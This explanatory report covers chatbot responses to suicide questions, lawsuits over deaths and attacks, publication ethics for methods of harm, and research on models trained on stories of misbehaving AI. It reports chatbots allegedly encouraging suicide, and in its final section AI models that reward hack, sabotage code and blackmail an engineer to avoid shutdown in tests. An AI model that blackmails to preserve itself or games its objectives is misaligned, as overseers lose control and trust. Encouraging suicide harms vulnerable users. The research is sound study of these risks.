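In March 2026, Cantor's team tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta on 30 questions about suicide, which 13 clinicians had rated by how risky a direct answer would be. The team asked each model each question 100 times through the ordinary app and 100 times through the API, the connection that other companies use to build products on the same model. Software checked each of the 30,000 replies and labeled it direct if it gave specific information or guidance on the question. These labels matched those of human reviewers on 96% of a sample.

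| Risk of answering, as clinicians rated it | Questions | Direct answers in the app | Direct answers through the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 6 | 4.6% | 24.8% |
| High | 5 | 48.4% | 80.1% |
| Medium | 10 | 70.9% | 87.3% |
| Low | 5 | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Very low | 4 | 99.1% | 100.0% |

The apps almost always declined the most dangerous questions but answered about half of those in the next most dangerous group. About a quarter of their direct answers to questions in these two groups didn't refer the user to a crisis service. The difference between the columns matters most for companies that build games, school tools or counselling services on these models, because they may assume that the apps' protections come with the model.

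The averages depend heavily on the choice of questions. One question drew 125 of the apps' 138 direct answers in the top row. Some of the questions are requests for help, so a direct answer can also be what the user needs.

An earlier test by the RAND Corporation, published in 2025, put the same 30 questions to older models and found too much caution. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) recounts that ChatGPT declined every question asking for support, and that Gemini would not say how many Americans die by suicide each year. In March 2026 four of the five apps gave direct answers about 98% of the time to four questions from people seeking help for themselves or a friend. The exception was Grok's app, which never directly answered a user who reported suicidal thoughts and asked for advice. (A reply that declined to advise but named a support service did not count as direct.)

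The older models were also stricter about the most dangerous questions. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment*, a review, reports that all three chatbots in the 2025 test declined to answer questions rated very high risk. Developers seem to have made their models more willing to answer in general, which is helpful when users ask about support but harmful when they ask about methods. This comparison is rough because the two tests covered different sets of companies.

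According to *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, one study of 29 chatbots found that most offered emergency resources but often got the details wrong. In another study, only 4% of replies contained evidence-based suicide-prevention content.

Nearly all of these tests use a single question and a single reply, but a person in trouble may reveal it slowly. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) describes a more realistic method. Software played users at four levels of risk, some frank and some guarded, in 90 conversations with general-purpose chatbots, and six clinicians rated the results. Each conversation could last at most 20 turns, however, while some of those now in dispute in court went on for months.

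These studies all grade what chatbots write and don't measure the effects on people who read it. No randomised trial appears to have tested whether talking to a general-purpose chatbot makes suicidal thoughts or suicides more or less common. Claims that chatbots have caused deaths come mainly from lawsuits.

### The lawsuits over suicides

By December 2026, one judge in San Francisco was overseeing 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Most allege product liability, negligence or wrongful death. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, which would protect it from the stricter rules of product liability.

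In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT became their son's confidant and that OpenAI failed to stop the conversations, although it already blocked requests for copyrighted material (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). OpenAI denies responsibility and attributes the harm to misuse of ChatGPT. In January 2026 the mother of a 40-year-old Colorado man alleged in a lawsuit that the chatbot had romanticised death and encouraged him to die. OpenAI replied that it was reviewing the claims and had kept improving how ChatGPT responds to distress (CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges*).

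The allegation closest to a template hazard comes from the parents of a 15-year-old Lebanese boy who died in April 2026. They say ChatGPT moved from his reading on Stoicism to darker philosophy and described the deaths of ancient thinkers admiringly. If so, it gave him both an example and approval of it. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), the family says he had no history of mental illness and that police named the conversations as a contributing factor. Even if both statements are true, they can't show what would have happened without the chatbot.

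Two further suits concern a Connecticut man who killed his mother and himself in August 2025. His mother's estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions (Fortune, 2025), and his own estate brought a separate case in federal court. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss that case as a duplicate of the first. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, the judge was deciding whether both suits could proceed, not whether ChatGPT caused the deaths.

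State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the eight mainly accuse the company of claiming without good grounds that its products were safe. A state could win on that claim without proving that a conversation caused any particular death.

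Lawyers on both sides choose which passages to quote from very long records, so the complaints can't show how often chatbots encourage suicide. But even one authentic transcript could show that it happens, and a question-and-answer test might never find that behavior.

### Attackers who used chatbots

On 10 February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school. OpenAI had closed the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its safety system flagged conversations about gun violence, but had not told the police. Victims' families filed the first seven suits in April (Michigan Public, 2026), and by November there were 41. The plaintiffs now include the provincial government and the school district.

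OpenAI says this account did not meet its threshold for notifying the police. The plaintiffs say two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. Some plaintiffs also allege that public-relations officials overruled the safety team, which OpenAI disputes (OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026)).

In November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suits. It argued that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots and that it has no duty to warn, because neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. It also said that none of the more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026). On 17 December the judge is due to hear OpenAI's request to move the case to British Columbia.

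A low threshold for calling the police would produce many false alarms. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that reviewers see 100,000 alarming accounts a year, and ten belong to people who will go on to attack. A rule that catches nine of the ten and wrongly reports 1% of the others would send the police nine real cases and about 1,000 false ones. That might still be worthwhile if officers could check each report discreetly, but a visit from armed police can be dangerous for someone in a crisis. If the plaintiffs are right about the two employees, however, the failure at Tumbler Ridge came after detection, when the company decided not to act on the advice of the reviewers who had picked out the account.

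The other main case is a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 that killed two people. One victim's widow alleges that ChatGPT told the accused man what sort of shooting would get national attention. If it did, it described the reward that campaigners try to remove by withholding killers' names. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's defence that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the court in November 2026 to dismiss the amended suits as well.

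Neither case shows that the attack depended on a chatbot. Dated chat records could help show whether it did, just as diaries could help show whether attackers with role models would have acted without them. The chat history in the Tumbler Ridge case contains more than 29,000 messages. OpenAI wants all of it to stay sealed, arguing that disclosure could affect the police investigation, while the province and the school district would black out only the sensitive parts. Researchers have good reason to want access, but publishing the whole record would give the attacker something like a manifesto.

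### A trial of instructions

The best evidence on whether chatbots make people more capable comes from biology. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use chatbots and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on laboratory tasks requiring skills that could be used for medicine or to cause harm.

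The main outcome was success in all three core tasks. Four people with chatbots succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with chatbots greatly reducing the success rate or more than doubling it.

The trial was too small for tasks this hard. The researchers had expected 19% of the internet group to succeed, and at the actual rate they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Other results suggest that the chatbots may have helped. On one task, 69% of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the chatbot group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that chatbots made success 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

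Hong and colleagues tested the models without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so safeguards don't explain the weak effect. But the models date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case. More capable models have appeared since, and people have had more practice with them. The trial also can't show how much a chatbot would help someone with training.

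The result also does not carry over to suicide, which requires no rare skill. Instructions for suicide are dangerous because they may lead someone to a method they are less likely to survive.

### Which reporting rules carry over

WHO wrote its guidelines for people who publish, but most of the reasons behind them apply to a private answer too.

| Rule for journalists | Should a chatbot follow it? | Why |
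|---|---|---|
| Leave out the method | Yes, more strictly | Someone who asks about methods is more likely to be at risk than an average reader |
| Don't romanticise or normalise suicide | Yes, for the whole conversation | Replies that adapt to a user can drift towards the user's view |
| Don't give a single cause | Yes | A user with the same trouble may identify with the person who died |
| Report stories of coping | Yes, if they are true | Trials suggest that such stories reduce suicidal thoughts |
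| Say where to find help | Yes, with correct local details | A wrong number may end the search for help |
| Avoid prominent or repeated stories | In part | A chatbot has no front page, but it can avoid raising the subject unprompted |
| Keep "suicide" out of headlines | No | A plain word is best when asking people whether they are in danger |
| Withhold the names of mass killers | Only weakly | A private answer adds almost nothing to a killer's fame, though an admiring portrait could still make him a role model |

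The first rule matters even though the facts are already public, which is the usual objection to it. A chatbot can gather scattered facts, compare them and answer follow-up questions, which saves a person at risk the effort that might have given the crisis time to pass. Comparisons between methods are the most dangerous, because they could steer someone to a more lethal one. Nurses, novelists and worried parents have good reasons to ask, but most of their questions can be answered without comparing methods. For example, a parent can still get advice on making a home safer.

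The rule against romanticising suicide is harder for a chatbot to follow than for an editor. An editor can check a story once before it runs, but a chatbot must follow the rule through hundreds of replies to someone who may be arguing the opposite. One of the 30 questions in the Cantor study came from a person who felt out of options and asked whether suicide could be justified. The apps answered directly 19% of the time and the APIs 57%. The study didn't record whether those answers said yes or no, which matters far more than whether they were direct.

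Stories of coping may suit a chatbot particularly well, because it can choose one that resembles the user's situation. The story should be true, because users may feel deceived if they learn that the chatbot invented a survivor, and because most of the evidence for the Papageno effect comes from accounts of real people.

### A request about a celebrity's death

Suppose a famous singer has died by suicide and a million people ask a chatbot for a summary. If they resemble ChatGPT's users in general, about 1,500 of them will also show signs of suicidal planning that week. The number is probably higher, since the news may interest people who are already thinking about suicide. The rest want to know what happened, and the chatbot often can't distinguish the two groups.

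A good summary would state that the singer died by suicide, give the date and focus mostly on the singer's life and work. It would leave out the method, the place and any note, and it wouldn't blame the death on a divorce or a bad review. It would end with one sentence on where to find help. If the user then asks how the singer died, the chatbot can explain that it leaves out methods because publicity about them has led to further deaths, and offer to help with something else. A biographer who needs the detail can get it from official records.

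If a user making the same request wrote an hour earlier that they couldn't go on, the chatbot should put off the summary and ask directly whether they are thinking about suicide. Asking is safe according to WHO's advice that talking openly about suicide doesn't cause it. The chatbot should also help the user reach someone they trust or a crisis line. Unlike a newspaper, it has to respond to what the user says next. If the user says the singer is at peace now, the chatbot shouldn't agree.

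### Does refusal drive people away?

People may tell a chatbot things they would tell nobody else, because it is always available and they don't fear being judged. If it answers with a stock refusal, they may conclude that the subject is shameful, or look for a forum where others will encourage them. Cantor and colleagues warn that refusing to engage can do harm if it leaves someone without help.

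This is a strong objection to refusing to discuss the subject at all, as some of the older models nearly did. It is a much weaker objection to withholding methods, because a chatbot can decline to describe a method and still ask what has happened, stay in the conversation and suggest whom to call. Some people will leave anyway and find the method elsewhere. Giving it to them would keep them talking, but it would also make an attempt more dangerous.

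Nobody seems to have measured what people do after a refusal. A developer could randomly vary the wording of its refusals, withholding the method in every version, and count how many users keep talking and how many follow a link to a crisis line. With 1.2 million users a week, the developer would have an answer within days.

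## Writing publicly about methods of harm

A chatbot can decide what to tell each person who asks. The author of a report makes one decision for all its readers and can't take it back. Analysts who write threat assessments, companies that publish incident reports or safety tests, scientists and historians all have to describe how someone did harm, or could. (Readers who are struggling can call or text 988 in the United States and Canada, or ring Samaritans on 116 123 in the United Kingdom and Ireland, at any time.)

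Nearly all the evidence on imitation comes from news and entertainment, and most of it concerns suicide. Someone writing a technical report can use it to decide what to check, but not to predict how much harm the report will do.

### "It is already public"

Bostrom argues that discussing a known method of harm still makes it stand out, which he calls an attention hazard. This is his reply to the usual defence of printing a dangerous detail, that anyone can already find it. His argument is particularly awkward for threat assessments, because the more accurately defenders identify their own worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an attacker. The al-Qaeda memo of 1999 is an example of the hazard he describes.

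The rise in deaths by a familiar method after a celebrity's suicide gives him some support, although part of the rise must come from the celebrity's example, not just from attention.

The defence that a fact is already public is stronger when the audience knows the fact well. In Taiwan, deaths by a new method stayed high after newspapers reduced their coverage of it, which suggests that one more article would have added little by then. But people also call a fact public when it appears only in a journal that a few dozen specialists have read. Putting that fact on a front page is close to publishing it for the first time. An author who gathers scattered facts into one account also does some of an attacker's searching for him, even if every fact has a published source.

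A writer should therefore ask how many of the people who might misuse a detail would have come across it anyway. The defence works if nearly all of them would have.

### When suppression attracts attention

Trying to hide an idea can draw attention to it. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices the attempt may conclude that the idea is valuable and put more work into it. His example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

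One bestseller can't show how often bans backfire, because people are more likely to remember bans that failed than bans that worked. Vienna's newspapers agreed to stop covering subway suicides, and deaths in the subway stayed lower for years. Nobody had banned the coverage, so readers had little reason to look for the missing stories.

An author can also leave a detail out without drawing attention to it. A general note that the report omits operational detail is safer than a blacked-out line, which shows an attacker which step matters.

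Secrecy has drawbacks even when it works. Bostrom quotes Arthur Kantrowitz's argument that people inside secretive institutions use access to secrets to get ahead, which gives them a reason to exaggerate the danger of openness. A company that withholds part of an incident report may be protecting the public or itself. Bostrom also describes a "norm hazard", the risk that convenient exceptions will weaken the habit of telling the truth. He suggests this may be the strongest reason for a nearly absolute commitment to free speech and inquiry.

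### What publication gains

People can only fix a weakness they know about. The safety barrier at the Swiss suicide site followed press attention, and coverage of past shootings helps friends and relatives recognise the warning signs of a new one.

Publication also lets outsiders hold institutions to account. People can debate whether OpenAI should have called the police before the Tumbler Ridge attack only because they learned that it had earlier closed the attacker's account. Better policy depends on publication too. Researchers could not have traced the spread of a new suicide method across East Asia if governments had not published deaths by method.

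Nobody has measured these gains as carefully as researchers have measured suicides after publicity, so a conscientious writer may give too much weight to the harms, which have been measured better. Bostrom thinks that ignoring an information hazard is often the best response, because the benefits of information can far exceed its harms.

But people may say less if they know everything will be published. Bostrom cites a study that found evidence that members of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee voiced less dissent once they knew detailed transcripts would be published. Engineers writing an incident report may be just as guarded if every draft will be public. Writing a frank internal report and then a shorter public one would avoid some of this.

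### Questions for a writer

Convergence Analysis points out that a text can be an information hazard even if it never leads to harm, so a writer has to judge the risk before publishing. The evidence suggests five questions to ask.

1. Is there a vivid person to identify with? Many of the attackers who copied Columbine admired or identified with the earlier attackers.
2. Is the method new to this audience? The largest increases in suicide deaths followed news of methods that were new to a place.
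3. Does the account show success or a reward? American hijackers copied successes but not failures.
4. How many people will read it, and how many of them are at risk? A million American adults include about 180 who will die by suicide in a year. At the recent rate, the same million would produce a public mass shooter about once in fifty years.
5. Can the text make its point without the detail? The evidence on new methods makes this worth asking every time, and omitting a detail that does no work costs nothing.

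When a historian writes a book about Columbine for general readers, the main danger is in how it portrays the attackers, because the method is already familiar. Later attackers copied their writings word for word, which is a good reason to paraphrase those writings. Correcting the story that they were bullied outcasts taking revenge may also help, because it gives readers less to identify with. The book can still explain the warning signs and the police response in full.

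The risks of an AI developer's report on misuse are almost the reverse of those in coverage of a suicide or mass shooting. If a gang uses a company's chatbot to run a new kind of fraud, few readers of the company's report will identify with an anonymous account, but the scheme may be new to them, and some will be professional criminals. If the company closed the accounts at once, the report describes a failed fraud, but if the fraud ran for months and made millions, the report shows criminals that the scheme works. The public still needs those figures to judge the company. The company should therefore publish how long the fraud lasted and what it cost, and share the prompts and the tricks that evaded detection privately with other developers.

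Someone writing a fictional risk scenario, such as a story in which terrorists cause a disaster, has the most freedom, because readers have to believe that the plot could work but don't need to be able to carry it out. People copied the televised airline bomb threat in real life, which suggests that letting the villain lose is not enough protection. A scenario with a new scheme that is realistic and easy to carry out therefore needs more care than one with a charismatic villain and an impossible machine.

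### A break-even calculation

Suppose a researcher finds a weakness that a lone attacker could use to kill ten people. She can publish only an outline of the problem or include the technical details.

In a hypothetical case, five readers would seriously consider an attack, and none would otherwise learn of the weakness. Other people already know about it and will kill 20 people over the next ten years unless someone fixes it.

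| | Outline | Added by the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in each of the five readers' chance of carrying out an attack | 0.2 points | 0.8 points |
| Expected deaths caused | 5 × 0.002 × 10 = 0.1 | 5 × 0.008 × 10 = 0.4 |
| Rise in the chance that someone fixes the weakness | 10 points | 1 point |
| Expected deaths prevented | 0.10 × 20 = 2 | 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 |

The outline prevents more deaths than it causes if it raises the chance of a fix by more than half a percentage point (0.1 ÷ 20), and it raises it by ten. The detail would have to raise the chance by more than two further points, but it raises it by only one. The full report still looks worthwhile, since it prevents 2.2 deaths and causes 0.5, but that comparison is misleading because the outline's benefits hide the fact that adding the detail causes more deaths than it prevents.

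The same calculation can account for the defence that a detail is "already public". If more than half of the five readers would have found the detail anyway, printing it causes fewer than 0.2 deaths and is worthwhile. The researcher may do better, though, to send it only to the people who can fix the weakness.

The result depends most on how many readers would consider an attack, which nobody knows. If the number were 100 instead of five, the outline would cause as many deaths as it prevents. The deadliness of the attack matters less, because a deadlier attack raises both the deaths caused and the deaths prevented.

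### Language models trained on accounts of bad AI behaviour

Developers build a chatbot by first training a language model to predict enormous amounts of text, a stage called pretraining. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. The pretraining text, much of it from the internet, includes science fiction about murderous computers and research on real AI failures. For example, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud.

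Such text could act as a bad example. Alex Turner argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025) that training a model to predict a blog post about AI having bad goals makes the model more likely to adopt bad goals. Researchers call an AI system "misaligned" when it pursues aims its developers didn't intend, so this hypothesis is called self-fulfilling misalignment.

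An early test came from the AI company Anthropic. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained five models on generated documents claiming that Anthropic's model Claude often reward hacks, which means getting a high score in a way that violates the intent of the task. The documents contained no demonstrations of reward hacking. In the largest model, it rose from 4.7% to 9.1% of responses. Documents claiming that Claude never reward hacks reduced the rate to 3.5%. One of the five models showed no increase, and realistic post-training removed nearly all of the increase in the worst behaviours.

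Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four small models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each (a token is a word or part of one). The models differed only in the text about AI in their training data. The team then gave them thousands of scenarios, each with a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. For some of these scenarios, but not the rest, the team had written synthetic documents about AI systems in similar situations.

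| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker than the headline suggests. Adding them raised the share of misaligned answers from 45% to 51% on the matching questions and made no difference on the held-out ones. A model that picked at random would score 50%, so the rise may mean only that the model's preference for the aligned answer weakened. Removing text about AI had a larger effect, but the filter removed general discussion of AI as well as stories about evil machines, so we can't tell which mattered.

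After post-training, the model trained on the extra bad examples chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. In other versions of the experiment that added the documents only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm lasted.

The main evidence against the hypothesis is OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026. OpenAI trained copies of a model the size of its o4-mini on the documents that Tice's team had released, then trained the copies to reason. On the two-choice questions, the copies differed in the expected direction, but by less. In more realistic conversations, the copy trained on good examples and the copy trained on bad ones behaved about equally well, and at least as well as a copy that had seen neither. The three did not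 differ significantly on average across tasks where the model acted on its own. OpenAI used far fewer documents than Tice's team and added them late in training, so its results don't rule out an effect from a whole internet of such text.

Anthropic nevertheless blames such text for the behavior of its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company traced this to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the research behind the statement, reports that blackmail fell from 65% to 19% of trials after a model was trained on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about admirable AI.

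But training that fixes a behavior doesn't show what caused it. Kutasov and colleagues also got large improvements by training a model to give people advice about ethical dilemmas, and that doesn't mean the blackmail came from a lack of such advice in the training data. To test whether science fiction caused the blackmail, they would have to remove it from the training data and see whether the blackmail stopped.

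### Should writers worry about training data?

*Consider keeping your threat models private*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, draws on the Anthropic experiment to advise authors to keep an AI risk private if it is new, hard to spot or especially horrific, and to discuss most others openly. That is close to the advice for human readers, but the case for silence is weaker here because one author's report is unlikely to matter. Most of the change that Hu and colleagues saw took about 59 million tokens, or nearly 900 books of 50,000 words. Tice and colleagues added the equivalent of about 80,000 such books on misbehaving AI to get a six-point change.

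In the LessWrong discussion of Turner's post, one commenter makes the same point about self-censorship, and another worries that people will use the hypothesis to mock anyone who warns about AI. An AI system might also seek power because power is useful for almost any goal, and silence would not prevent that. Developers choose the training text and can add good examples to it, so they are in a much better position to act than authors. An author who is still concerned could post on a page that only logged-in users can see, which would keep out most of the software that collects training data.

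The comparison with human imitation partly holds. Hu's documents changed what models did without demonstrating the behaviour, much as an example can influence people without instructing them. Good examples also seem to help, as they do in the Papageno effect. Resemblance may matter too. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that AI assistants absorb traits from human characters who resemble them, which sounds like identification. But many of those traits were arbitrary quirks that no one would copy out of admiration or hope of a reward, such as mentioning bees after an unrelated trigger.

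*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the hypothesis that models learn to simulate the many speakers in their training text, and that post-training builds the assistant from fragments of those speakers. On this view, bad examples matter because they change the model's prediction of what an AI would do next, which doesn't require any admiration for the examples.

Readers and language models differ in who is at risk from a harmful example. A news story about a suicide is dangerous because a few of its many readers are already in crisis, and one story can reach them at that moment. A language model has no such crises, but it is trained on the story along with billions of others, and any change in its behaviour then affects everyone who uses it. Developers can also test a model before release and retrain it, while editors have no comparable way to check or correct a story's effect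 on readers.

Some questions are much easier to answer for models than for people. The experiments by Hu, Tice and OpenAI did not compare stories in which a misbehaving AI succeeds with stories in which it fails. If an example's success influences models as it seems to have influenced hijackers, the stories in which the AI succeeds should do more harm. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on the same stories with different endings.
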